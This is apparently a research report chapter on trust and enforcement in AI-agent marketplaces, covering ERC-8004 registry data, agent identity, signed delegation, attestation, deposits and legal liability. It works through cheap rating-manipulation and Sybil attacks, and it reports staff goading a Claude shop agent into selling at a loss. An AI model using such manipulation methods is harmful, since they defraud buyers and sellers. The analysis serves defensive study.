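A freight seller that registers gets a token and can link it to a file that lists its services and how to reach them. After a sale, the buyer's agent can post a rating, such as 95 with the label "quality", and attach proof of payment. The buyer can revoke the rating, but the entry stays visible. Anyone can add a reply, so the seller can answer a false complaint. The Reputation Registry lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators.

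The Validation Registry is meant for auditors. An auditor could repeat an agent's work and stake a deposit on the result, supply a cryptographic proof of the computation, or use secure hardware that certifies which program ran. These methods are better at showing that the right program ran than at showing that the freight prices are true. Xiong and colleagues, who studied all three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, found no working Validation Registry on any of them, so up to that date ERC-8004 consisted in practice of names and ratings.

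### Names without agents

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating in that period. They also downloaded the registration files and checked whether each had the required format and declared at least one service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
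| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file and a declared service. Most of the others seem to be placeholders. Operators who leave the link empty seldom fill it in later, and those who do usually act within a day.

Many registrations come from a few sources. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of all agents, and the top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of them. Ownership is much more even on BNB Smart Chain, but 85% of the agents with a usable description there share one of two stock descriptions. Some of the concentration is harmless. For example, the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. Still, a buyer who sees a hundred registered sellers can't infer that there are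 a hundred businesses, or even a hundred working programs.

The earliest registrations were even emptier. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000, which operators created in under eight hours on launch day. Only 72 had a registration file that Liu could retrieve and read. Owners transferred 1,816 of the tokens within about two weeks, mostly in the first day and a half, when the agents had hardly any record to pass on.

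The number of agent identities has kept growing. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of more than 550,000 on blockchains by October 2026. That count may cover more blockchains than Xiong and colleagues studied, and it doesn't show how many of the newer agents work.

On Base, more agents have ratings than offer services. When Xiong and colleagues checked in May, at least 20,000 of the 28,592 rated agents had no service declared in a valid file. A few may have taken their files down after doing business, but that can hardly explain most cases.

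### Numbers that measure different things

Xiong and colleagues argue that a trustworthy score must meet four conditions. Its ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few reviewers must not be able to change it at will, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it brings in. They find that scores in the Reputation Registry, as operators now use it, meet none of these conditions.

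The registry accepts almost any number with any label. Some reviewers rate quality from 0 to 100, some rate an agent's health from 0 to 5, some enter 1 if the agent answered and 0 if it didn't, and others record the agent's revenue in dollars. If the freight seller has a 95 for quality, a 1 for being reachable and a 1,600 for revenue, its average is about 565.

Buyers can ask for the average under a single label, but reviewers seem to use different scales even under the same label. On Ethereum, ratings labelled "review" have a median of 4, while a quarter of them are 86 or higher, so some reviewers apparently rated out of 5 and others out of 100. A seller rated 5 out of 5 would therefore appear worse than one rated 60 out of 100.

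Xiong and colleagues compared agents registered on several blockchains and found no significant correlation between their scores on different blockchains. If the scores measured something about the agents themselves, an agent that did well on one blockchain should tend to do well on another. The links between these registrations are also voluntary and unverified, so an operator can leave out the blockchain where its agent has a bad record.

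### How one rating ruins an average

The registry's own summary function returns a plain average of the ratings a buyer selects. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating can move the average to any target *t*. The attacker needs to enter

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. To bring its average down to 0, an attacker would enter a single rating of −1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The registry would accept this rating because its only limit is a number with 38 zeros. A dishonest seller could use the same method to lower its rivals' scores or, through a second wallet, to raise its own.

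Limiting each rating to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack but not a slower one that uses many low ratings. By the same arithmetic, 171 ratings of 0 would push the most-rated agent below 90, and they would cost 46 cents at the typical fee on Base. A median resists extreme values much better than an average, but an attacker who can add unlimited ratings can still outnumber the honest reviewers. Adding 1,553 zeros would bring the agent's median to 0 and cost a little over $4 on Base.

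Most agents' scores are much easier to manipulate because they are based on so few ratings. Rated agents have an average of two ratings on Ethereum, four on Base and seven on BNB Smart Chain. A seller with a single rating of 80 can raise its average to 90 with one rating of 100. Xiong and colleagues examined labels that reviewers seem to score out of 100 and found that one top rating is enough to lift the median agent to 90 on every blockchain. Between 68% and 88% of agents need five or fewer top ratings to reach 90.

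### Ratings without purchases

Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings include neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Reviewers may have bought something without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked the payment records on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent anyone a payment in the form that x402 uses. The other 93.8% wrote 94.9% of the ratings.

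These figures don't prove that nearly all the ratings are fake. An operator might pay from one wallet and write reviews from another. Many of the labels, such as "liveness" and "contractrisk", also suggest automated checks of whether an agent responds or its code looks safe, which don't require a purchase. An honest monitoring service would therefore count as a reviewer without purchases. A buyer could learn from its ratings whether the freight seller's server is running, but not whether the seller delivers real prices.

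Most of the ratings that have a payment reference come from one marketplace system, the Agent Commerce Protocol. On Base, 669 ratings identify an x402 payment, and in 668 cases the payment went to the same escrow contract, which belongs to the protocol. The contract holds the client's payment while the seller works. An evaluator may check the result, and the contract then pays the seller or, if the job fails or expires, refunds the client. The marketplace built this escrow on top of x402, which has none itself.

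Even these payments are hard for an outsider to trace to a particular seller. Clients all pay into one shared contract, their deposits carry no job number, and the contract pays sellers at addresses that don't match the wallets they declare in ERC-8004. Direct payments can be just as ambiguous, because several agents may share a wallet. As a result, some trades can't be attributed to a seller even though every payment is public.

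### The price of a good reputation

Posting a rating costs only the network's transaction fee, and one rating is enough to lift the median agent to 90. The median cost of a manipulation is therefore $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

These amounts are far below what theory requires. By the earlier calculation for entry fees, a new name would have to cost a seller of 50-cent data 33 cents, about 120 times the 0.27-cent price of a rating on Base. A cost of 0.27 cents deters cheating only on sales of up to about 0.4 cents. A cheat that returns under a new name also pays a transaction fee to register it, but doesn't need to leave a deposit.

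Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of manipulating an agent's score with the x402 payments that agents on Base received. The median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of moving its score, and the average was $16.74. Manipulation is therefore cheap relative to the business that a score might influence, but past revenue doesn't show how much a manipulator would earn from fraud. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether manipulated scores cost anyone money, and because median revenue was so low, there may have been little to steal so far.

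### Reviewers with a common source of money

A new wallet can't post a rating until someone sends it some of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybils. For each reviewer, they found the address that first sent it money, then the address that first funded that one, and so on back to the original source. They grouped reviewers who shared a source, including across blockchains, and flagged them as possible members of one coordinated campaign. They then recalculated the scores without the flagged reviewers' ratings.

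| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents that keep at least one rating | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on agents that had both kinds | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

Across the three blockchains, only about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents keep any rating. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 wallets wrote nearly all the feedback.

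Reviewers who get money from the same source may still have different owners. A platform may pay the first fees for thousands of independent users, and strangers may withdraw their first coins from the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues reduce the risk of grouping unrelated reviewers by ignoring smart contracts that fund wallets, and they call the groups "candidate" campaigns. The method can also miss Sybils, because a careful operator can fund each wallet from a different source.

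The reviewers' behaviour gives the suspicion some support. In the largest groups, wallets rated long lists of agents one after another, using the same few scores and labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. An honest automated auditor would also go down a list and use standard labels, but it could do so from one wallet and would gain credibility by keeping the same address. Using many wallets makes more sense for someone who wants the ratings to appear to come from many independent reviewers.

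The flagged reviewers' motives are less clear. On Ethereum, their ratings raised the typical affected agent's score by 11 points, which is consistent with sellers praising themselves. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged ratings lowered scores by 9 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Some operators may have been attacking rivals, while others may have been filling the registry with routine scores for reasons unrelated to any sale, especially on BNB Smart Chain, where most ratings are between 70 and 80.

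Liu's data from Ethereum show a similar concentration without relying on the source of funds. A single address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings that the first 10,000 agents received. That address could belong to a diligent monitor or a manipulator, but either way, a buyer who took the average would mostly be getting one party's opinion.

### The designers' answer

ERC-8004's designers did not intend the raw average rating to be a trust signal. As Xiong and colleagues explain, the specification warns that an average over all reviewers is easy to manipulate with false identities, so a buyer who uses the summary function must supply a list of reviewers whose ratings should count. The designers left the labels open so that people could record anything from response times to investment returns. They expected other companies to build scoring systems and ways of rating reviewers on top of the registry.

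This fairly answers the charge that the design is broken. A buyer that trusts one auditor can request only that auditor's ratings, and false reviewers will not affect the result, however many there are. This filtering works because trust starts from a known party, as it does in the flow-based scores described earlier.

But the answer still leaves a purchasing agent that has just found an unknown freight seller to work out which of the seller's reviewers are honest, which is the hardest part of the problem. Xiong and colleagues found that no system for rating reviewers had emerged by May. Some companies calculate their own scores. Helixa, for example, ignores the registry's average and scores agents on Base from 0 to 100. Such a service can correct for mismatched scales and extreme values, but if it relies on the registry's ratings, it still uses feedback that nearly always lacks evidence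 of a purchase.

The registry would still fail as a trust signal if every reviewer flagged as a Sybil were independent. Its ratings use incompatible scales and come without proof of a sale, and on two of the three blockchains anyone could outweigh them for less than a cent.

### Agents that traded real goods

Blockchain records contain many ratings but little information about how agents bargain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run three small projects in which agents traded real goods on behalf of its staff.

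*Project Vend* (2025) describes the earliest case, in which a Claude model ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The shop lost money over time, and employees goaded the model into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. They were manipulating a live trading agent, although they were doing it for fun and in a single shop. The buyers paid the agreed price, so a rule against non-delivery or non-payment would not have covered what they did. The harm was visible in the shop's accounts.

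Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents represented both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system for a week, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

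The employees knew they would hand over the goods to colleagues in person, so the project is weak evidence about delivery between strangers. It still shows a good deal about how well agents bargain.

Anthropic secretly ran three copies of the market alongside the real one. In the real market and one copy, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two copies, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Nobody carried out the deals made in the copies, but the copies let Anthropic compare how the same person, with the same goods and instructions, did with each model.

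People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not sell more of their items or pay less for what they bought. They sold at higher prices, but almost entirely because they initially asked for more. These comparisons are too small to rule out modest effects.

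In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. Anthropic later re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the choice of model affected the negotiated outcomes more than the instructions did. Both projects used only Anthropic's own models and staff, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that a stronger model is worth paying for. But Project Deal assigned models at random, so the stronger model's advantage there is hard to attribute to other causes.

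### Losses that nobody reports

Participants in Project Deal did not seem to notice when they had weaker agents. After the trading, they rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

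With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. However, participants saw their results from all four markets side by side before ranking them, which real customers would not. The owner of the folding bike could compare $38 with $65, but in an ordinary market would see only the $38 and might be pleased to be rid of a broken bike.

An enforcement system that relies on complaints can't do anything about a loss like this. If the victim never notices, nobody complains, so the chance of a sanction is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter the seller. Ratings would not help either, because a seller's agent that regularly got the better of weak buyers would earn the same high fairness ratings as one that didn't.

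Bargaining skilfully broke no norm that the agents in Project Deal had accepted, and people have always differed in how well they haggle. But a market might well prohibit misleading a buyer's agent about a product, or charging more to customers whose agents seem easy to exploit. The loss would look the same to a single buyer in all three cases, because the goods would arrive as promised but at a somewhat higher price than the buyer might have paid.

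Project Swap adds another reason why a principal may not know whether to complain. Someone who receives a disappointing book can't easily tell whether the other agent oversold it or their own agent misunderstood their taste. Participants ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked whether their agents, after a five-minute chat, would put each pair in the same order. The agents agreed with their principals on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about what people wanted, not because they traded badly.

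Detecting this kind of unfairness requires someone who can compare many trades. Anthropic needed 782 deals to measure the price differences between models, and its estimates were still fairly uncertain even though many of the same items sold in several copies of the market. No single trader could have found these differences from its own purchases. A platform with access to every price could look for sellers who consistently charge some buyers more for the same file, and an auditor could send a strong and a weak purchasing agent to the same seller with identical requests. The freight seller is easy to test this way because it can sell the same file to both agents.

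## Proposals for agent identity, deposits and liability

If an auditor discovers that a seller's agent sends invented prices, this does little good unless someone can find the business behind the agent and make it pay. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several ways to do this. The table shows what each proposal would connect, whom traders would have to trust, and which of the five steps of enforcement it would help with: observing a breach, attributing it, judging it, imposing a sanction and changing behaviour.

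| Proposal | What it connects | Whom traders must trust | Steps it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | A running agent and information about it | The issuer of the ID | Attribution |
| Identity binding | An agent and a person or company | Whoever checks and stores the identity | Attribution |
| Signed permission | A purchase and the principal's instructions | The identity provider | Attribution, evidence for judgement |
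| Configuration attestation | An answer and the software that produced it | Usually the maker of the chip | Observation, attribution |
| Limit on trust flow | A payment and a chain of earlier dealings | A few starting agents | Sanction, and it caps losses |
| Deposit | A promise and money the seller can lose | Whoever decides on forfeiture | Sanction, effect |
| Body that defines breaches | A kind of conduct and a verdict | That body | Judgement |
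| Legal liability | An agent's acts and the business behind it | Courts and regulators | Judgement, sanction, effect |

### IDs for agents and their operators

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. The ID holds a unique identifier and information such as safety documentation, past incidents and links to related agents. If a freight seller's agent starts ten helper agents to approach buyers, their IDs could all link to it.

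A buyer can rely on an ID only if nobody has altered it, the stated issuer really issued it, and it belongs to the agent that presents it. Digital signatures and similar tools can verify all three. The buyer also has to trust the issuer, which is not a technical matter, and even an honest issuer can make mistakes. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's safety documentation.

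If an agent's ID lasts for only one session, a dishonest operator can copy the conversation into a new session and break the link to the old one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a more durable link called *identity binding*, which ties the verified identity of a person or company to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it to a buyer with a valid claim, as internet providers reveal customers' details in criminal investigations.

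Neither paper tests whether identified agents cheat less. Both argue from scenarios and from comparisons with aircraft, websites and ride-hailing, and the 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments. The comparisons are reasonable, but police can use a licence plate reported in a complaint to find the car, and an agent's ID may not have similar enforcement behind it.

### One purchase with a signed permission

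A seller may know who runs an agent without knowing what the principal allowed it to do. Many online services handle permissions with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an app access to a calendar, for example, without sharing a password. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is there to consent and that permission passes only once, from one program to one service. Neither assumption holds for agents. If operators use OAuth unchanged, an agent may present its user's credentials, and the service can't tell the agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name the user and the agent separately.

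*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, builds on this idea with three signed digital documents, or tokens. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, sets out the checks that the receiving side should make. Together they would work like this in the file trade:

1. The buyer's company signs in with an identity provider, which issues a token that identifies the company.
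2. The purchasing agent has its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limitations.
3. The company signs a *delegation token* that refers to both and sets limits. The agent may buy freight data only, for at most 10 per file and 200 in total, until the end of December.
4. The agent orders the file and presents the tokens.
5. The seller checks the signatures, then checks that the permission covers this purchase and is still valid.
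6. The seller applies its own limits and asks the company to confirm anything unusual or irreversible.
7. If every check succeeds, the seller accepts the order and the company gets a receipt, which it can use to challenge the purchase later. Otherwise the seller refuses and gives a reason.

These checks work even if an attacker has taken over the agent. If the agent tries to spend 1,000, the seller can see that it has permission to spend only 10.

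The seller can't enforce the total of 200 because it doesn't know what the agent has spent elsewhere. Someone who handles all of the agent's payments, such as a card issuer, has to keep count. This is harder when agents pass their permissions on to other agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common sign-in standard, requires that nobody pass on more permission than they have. An agent with permission to spend 200 could still let each of four helpers spend 200, or 800 in all, unless someone tracks the total.

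A signed permission mostly settles arguments about authority. If the company denies ordering the file, the seller can produce the delegation token, and if the agent buys weather data by mistake, the company can show that the purchase exceeded its instructions. The permission does not help a buyer who receives an empty file.

### "Know your agent" at the card networks

"Know your customer" rules require banks to check who their customers are. Companies now use the phrase "know your agent" for similar checks on software, and the card networks have built their own versions. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop checks the signature against a list of keys. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers with restrictions on their use.

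The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that UnionPay later completed a pilot of an open protocol in Hong Kong, and that Coinbase and the identity company World released AgentKit for "human-backed agents". World scans people's irises to confirm that each is a different person, so AgentKit can show that a real person is behind an agent without naming that person. This verification is close to the once-in-a-lifetime identifier that Friedman and Resnick described, if people don't lend or sell it.

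Technology firms are joining the networks' schemes. In June 2026 Visa agreed with OpenAI to let agents pay from within OpenAI's models, as Pizzolato (2026) reports in *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*

The card networks' main advantage for enforcement is their dispute system, which predates all of these schemes. If a shop takes a card payment and sends nothing, the customer's bank can reverse the payment through a *chargeback*, and a network can penalise or exclude shops with too many disputes. A basic x402 payment has no comparable way to settle disputes or punish sellers. But a dispute often costs the seller a fee of $15 or more on top of the refund, so the process is poorly suited to a $10 file and impractical for a 50-cent one.

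In April 2026, American Express introduced what The Payments Association calls the first purchase protection for agents from a card network. A network that pays for agents' mistakes has a reason to keep careless agents out, just as a money-back guarantee gives a marketplace a reason to remove cheats.

So far, the evidence comes mainly from pilots. ACS describes an Australian demonstration with Mastercard in which an agent found and booked accommodation in a ski resort. IT Brief Australia reports that Visa has begun controlled trials in Australia with banks and payment firms including ANZ and NAB. Such trials can show that an honest agent's payment goes through, but they provide little evidence about an operator that registers a shell company or changes the model after approval.

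The companies don't treat the problem as solved. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* reports that only one consumer in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone, and that most financial institutions expect fraud to increase significantly. Visa points out that the seller, like the user and the agent, needs a verifiable identity. The seller's identity matters most to the buyer of a freight file.

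### The banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America, NatWest and ING, warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and privacy breaches. According to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), they said the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protection, and that customers didn't know whom to turn to when something went wrong. They were also concerned about agents that type card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection.

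The banks want sellers and customers to know when an agent takes part in a transaction, and want agents' decisions to be more transparent. They also propose an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the agent had, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). In the file trade, a record that covers what happened after payment would be more useful than one that stops at authorisation, provided somebody other than the seller confirms delivery.

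Banks have a commercial interest in these rules because customers who move to other payment methods stop using the banks' cards. Banks also spoke up late, when payment and technology companies were already moving ahead, as Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*

Loosemore points out that all such schemes have a more basic gap, because many agents will never declare themselves. An agent that works inside its user's browser or phone can look exactly like the user. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to limit the action itself as well, with spending caps, fresh confirmation from the user and a way to undo mistakes. These measures protect an organisation whether or not it knows it is dealing with software.

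### Proving which software is running

A registered company can still replace a reliable model with a cheaper one that makes up prices. The card networks' checks would not reveal the change, because the company and its keys remain the same. To detect it, a buyer needs evidence of which model, instructions and tools produced the file.

*Attestation* uses secure hardware to provide some of that evidence. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. The buyer checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of a configuration an auditor has tested. If the operator changes any instruction that the fingerprint covers, the fingerprints no longer match, and the buyer knows the old ratings may not apply.

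Many agents send their questions to a model on another company's servers. The seller's hardware can then show which program asked a question, but not which model answered it, unless the model's host also provides attestation. The fingerprint also doesn't cover information the agent gathers while it works, so an approved agent will produce a worthless file if its operator feeds it false prices.

The operator may also have physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a person with such access to a server could extract its attestation keys using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker could then sign a false fingerprint. Hosting the agent with a reputable cloud company would reduce this risk, but buyers would have to trust that company too.

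*Zero-knowledge proofs* don't require trusting a chip. The operator publishes a fingerprint of its model and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that this model produced it, without revealing the weights. These proofs take a lot of computation. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported a method that took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Newer methods may be much faster, but an x402 payment settles in about a second, and a proof would have to be very cheap to be worthwhile for a 50-cent sale.

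Neither technique is yet a normal part of buying from an agent. OpenID Connect for Agents mentions attestation only as a possible addition to ordinary authentication. Attestation may be most practical in auditing, where a certificate could lapse automatically when the fingerprint changed.

### Privacy and exclusion

If every seller sees the same identifier, sellers can combine their records to follow an agent from one purchase to the next, as advertisers follow people with cookies. A company that buys freight prices for three new routes may reveal where it plans to expand. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records could also help attackers choose which agents to target, and that less anonymity could endanger people or discourage whistleblowers. Companies might rank users by the information in their IDs and unfairly refuse service to some.

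Compulsory IDs could also exclude people who run agents on their own computers. *IDs for AI Systems* relies mainly on large companies that host agents to issue IDs. It accepts that other users could lose access to services or have to switch to such a company, and suggests a free, automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. But a free ID that anyone can get automatically would not stop whitewashing, so the market would have to choose between easy access and reliable attribution.

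Biometric checks avoid some of these problems but create others. World requires a scan of a person's eyes but not their name, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to temporarily stop collecting such data.

The 2024 paper suggests requiring IDs only where agents can do serious harm, such as in large financial transactions. Services could still admit agents without IDs but limit how much those agents do. In the freight market, an anonymous seller might be allowed to offer cheap files but have to identify itself to an intermediary before taking an order for 1,000. The threshold would have to apply to a seller's total sales, because an anonymous operator could otherwise split a large fraud into many small ones.

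### Limiting what a stranger can take

AgentValve, the payment system based on links of trust, limits how much a seller can take, which reduces the need to know who the seller is. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 10,000 false names could collect 10,000 times as much as one name in a market that trusted sellers according to their number of good reviews, but no more than one name could under AgentValve.

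Under AgentValve, a new seller can pay a non-refundable fee of 10 for a link worth 10. If it cheats its first buyer out of 10, it only recovers the fee. If it delivers, it keeps the link, and the satisfied buyer adds a direct link equal to the price. This lets honest sellers expand, but it also lets a patient cheat steal more. After five honest sales to the same buyer, the seller has earned 20 and has a direct link worth 50. It could then take an order for 50 and disappear. AgentValve therefore limits losses but does not make every fraud unprofitable.

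The system also rejects many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues tried to send 100 payments through a network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 links, which they built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. The results depended on how long a chain of links could be and how many separate chains a payment could use.

| Longest chain | Most chains per payment | Payments approved | Most trust a saboteur can destroy for each unit it pays |
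|---|---|---|---|
| 2 links | 1 | 13% | 1 |
| 6 links | 4 | 41% | 5 |
| 10 links | 8 | 50% | 9 |

For 44% of the payments, the links between buyer and seller were too weak to carry the full amount at any setting. In a larger simulated network with six links per agent, every payment went through at the most generous setting, so refusals may become rarer as a market grows.

The last column shows the downside of generous settings. A negative report destroys trust along the whole chain that carried the payment, including links between honest agents. A dishonest buyer can exploit this by buying from honest sellers and rating them well, which creates links from the buyer to those sellers. It can then pay sellers further along the chain through these links and file false complaints about them. With chains of up to ten links, 10 spent on purchases could destroy up to 90 of other people's trust.

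Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that late complaints are another weakness. If the buyer has not reported by a deadline, AgentValve treats the sale as neutral and frees the trust for another payment. Suppose a dishonest seller can draw on links worth 20, the deadline is one day, and buyers discover fake prices only after 30 days. The seller could take 20 every day, or 600 before the first complaint. A longer deadline would reduce this loss but tie up honest sellers' trust for longer.

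### Deposits and who decides on forfeiture

A seller can also back a promise of good conduct by depositing its own money, which a program or platform releases only after buyers have had time to complain. An honest seller gets the deposit back, so it can be much larger than an entry fee.

Cheating brings an extra 6 per sale, so the seller that makes one sale per second and could cheat unnoticed for an hour would need a deposit of at least 21,600 to cover its possible gain. The deposit costs the seller only the interest, which is 2,160 a year at 10%. A seller that makes an honest sale every second earns that in nine minutes. A smaller seller could deposit 600 and have no more than 100 recent sales open to complaint at any time.

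These figures assume perfect judgement. If the judge punishes the seller in 80% of dishonest sales and 5% of honest ones, cheating raises the chance of losing the deposit by 75 percentage points, so the deposit must be at least 6/0.75, or 8 per sale. If the forfeited 8 goes to the buyer, a false complaint brings an average of 0.40, so complaining must cost more than that to deter liars. An honest victim, with an 80% chance of receiving 8, would still find complaining worthwhile.

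A marketplace can take an agent's deposit automatically when signed messages prove the breach. On Ethereum, the computers that maintain the blockchain lose part of their deposit if they sign two conflicting blocks. A data market could apply the same rule to a seller that signs exclusive rights to one file over to two buyers. But an empty file or an invented price doesn't produce conflicting signed messages, so a person or program has to decide who is telling the truth.

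Some blockchain systems leave this decision to a vote. UMA, which settles disputed facts for prediction markets, accepts a claim unless someone puts up money to challenge it. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote, and those in the minority lose some of their tokens. This gives voters a reason to follow the expected majority, which may be wrong. In March 2025 the voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries did not sign one until the end of April. A single holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

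A vote would also be far too expensive for one file. A deposit scheme for small trades would probably need a cheap automated judge, with random checks by a more careful one. The deposit provides the money for the sanction, but how well the sanction is applied depends on the automated judge.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Judges and bystanders can work together only if they agree on the rules. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who co-wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, has made this problem central to her work. In a model she published with the political scientist Barry Weingast in 2012, ordinary people impose most of the sanctions, but only if they expect others to punish the same conduct. They therefore need a shared *classification institution* that settles what deserves punishment. It can be a court, a council or custom, and it doesn't need police, but it must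 be clear, stable and impartial enough for people to predict its decisions.

Ostracism deters cheating only if enough buyers agree on what counts as a breach. With a discount factor of 0.9, at least two thirds of later buyers must refuse to deal with a seller that has cheated. Suppose every buyer hears that a seller sends six-week-old prices, but only half consider this a breach. The seller keeps the other half as customers and continues to send old prices. If a recognised body rules that such prices breach a promise of "last month's prices" and four in five buyers follow the ruling, the seller does better to send fresh prices.

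Hadfield proposes building AI agents with *normative competence*, the ability to notice what others penalise, work out which behaviour caused the penalty, and adjust. Such agents would also help enforce the rules. She argues that they will need classification institutions that work at the speed of software and issue rulings software can read. The need for speed is already visible outside commerce. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them.

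Before buying, a competent agent might look up the body's rulings, see that a seller has repeatedly broken them, and choose another seller. This costs the buyer almost nothing, unlike paying to punish a seller who cheated someone else.

Nobody has yet tested Hadfield's proposal in an open market, and experiments on language models give it mixed support. Most models will punish someone who has wronged a stranger, but some smaller ones have punished those who contributed most. An agent that learns local rules well would learn a cartel's minimum price as readily as a duty to deliver, so the institution's accountability matters as much as the agents' competence.

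Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have also proposed *regulatory markets*, in which governments license private regulators and companies choose among them. This could produce specialised regulators for data, travel or advertising much faster than legislation could. Sellers would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator, as they are with auditors, so the government would have to check the regulators' results.

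### Who answers for an agent in law

The law already allows lawsuits over an agent's broken promise. Most American states have adopted a uniform law from 1999 under which software can form a contract even if no person reviews the contract. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a model law with a similar approach in 2024. The contract normally binds the business that uses the agent. To show a breach of contract, a buyer who received nothing doesn't have to prove bad intent by the agent or its operator.

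Courts have had more trouble with cases that depend on what someone knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court judged whether one side had knowingly exploited the other's mistake by examining what its programmer knew when writing the program. It found no such knowledge and held that the exchange should not have cancelled the trades. When a language model sets prices, there may be nobody whose knowledge the court can examine, because no programmer chooses the prices in advance. Fraud raises the same difficulty because it usually requires that someone knew a statement was false.

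Businesses can be liable for their software's careless statements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses in March 2026 that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does.

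Customers may have less protection against their own agents. American law limits customers' losses from unauthorised electronic payments, but the Consumer Bankers Association warns that this limit may not apply when a customer has given payment details to an agent. The customer could then have to pay for the agent's mistakes. The association represents banks, which would otherwise bear some of that cost, but the legal uncertainty is a good reason for buyers to set low spending caps.

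The European Union's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026. They apply to injuries and to damage to private property or data, but not to purely financial losses, such as the price of a useless file.

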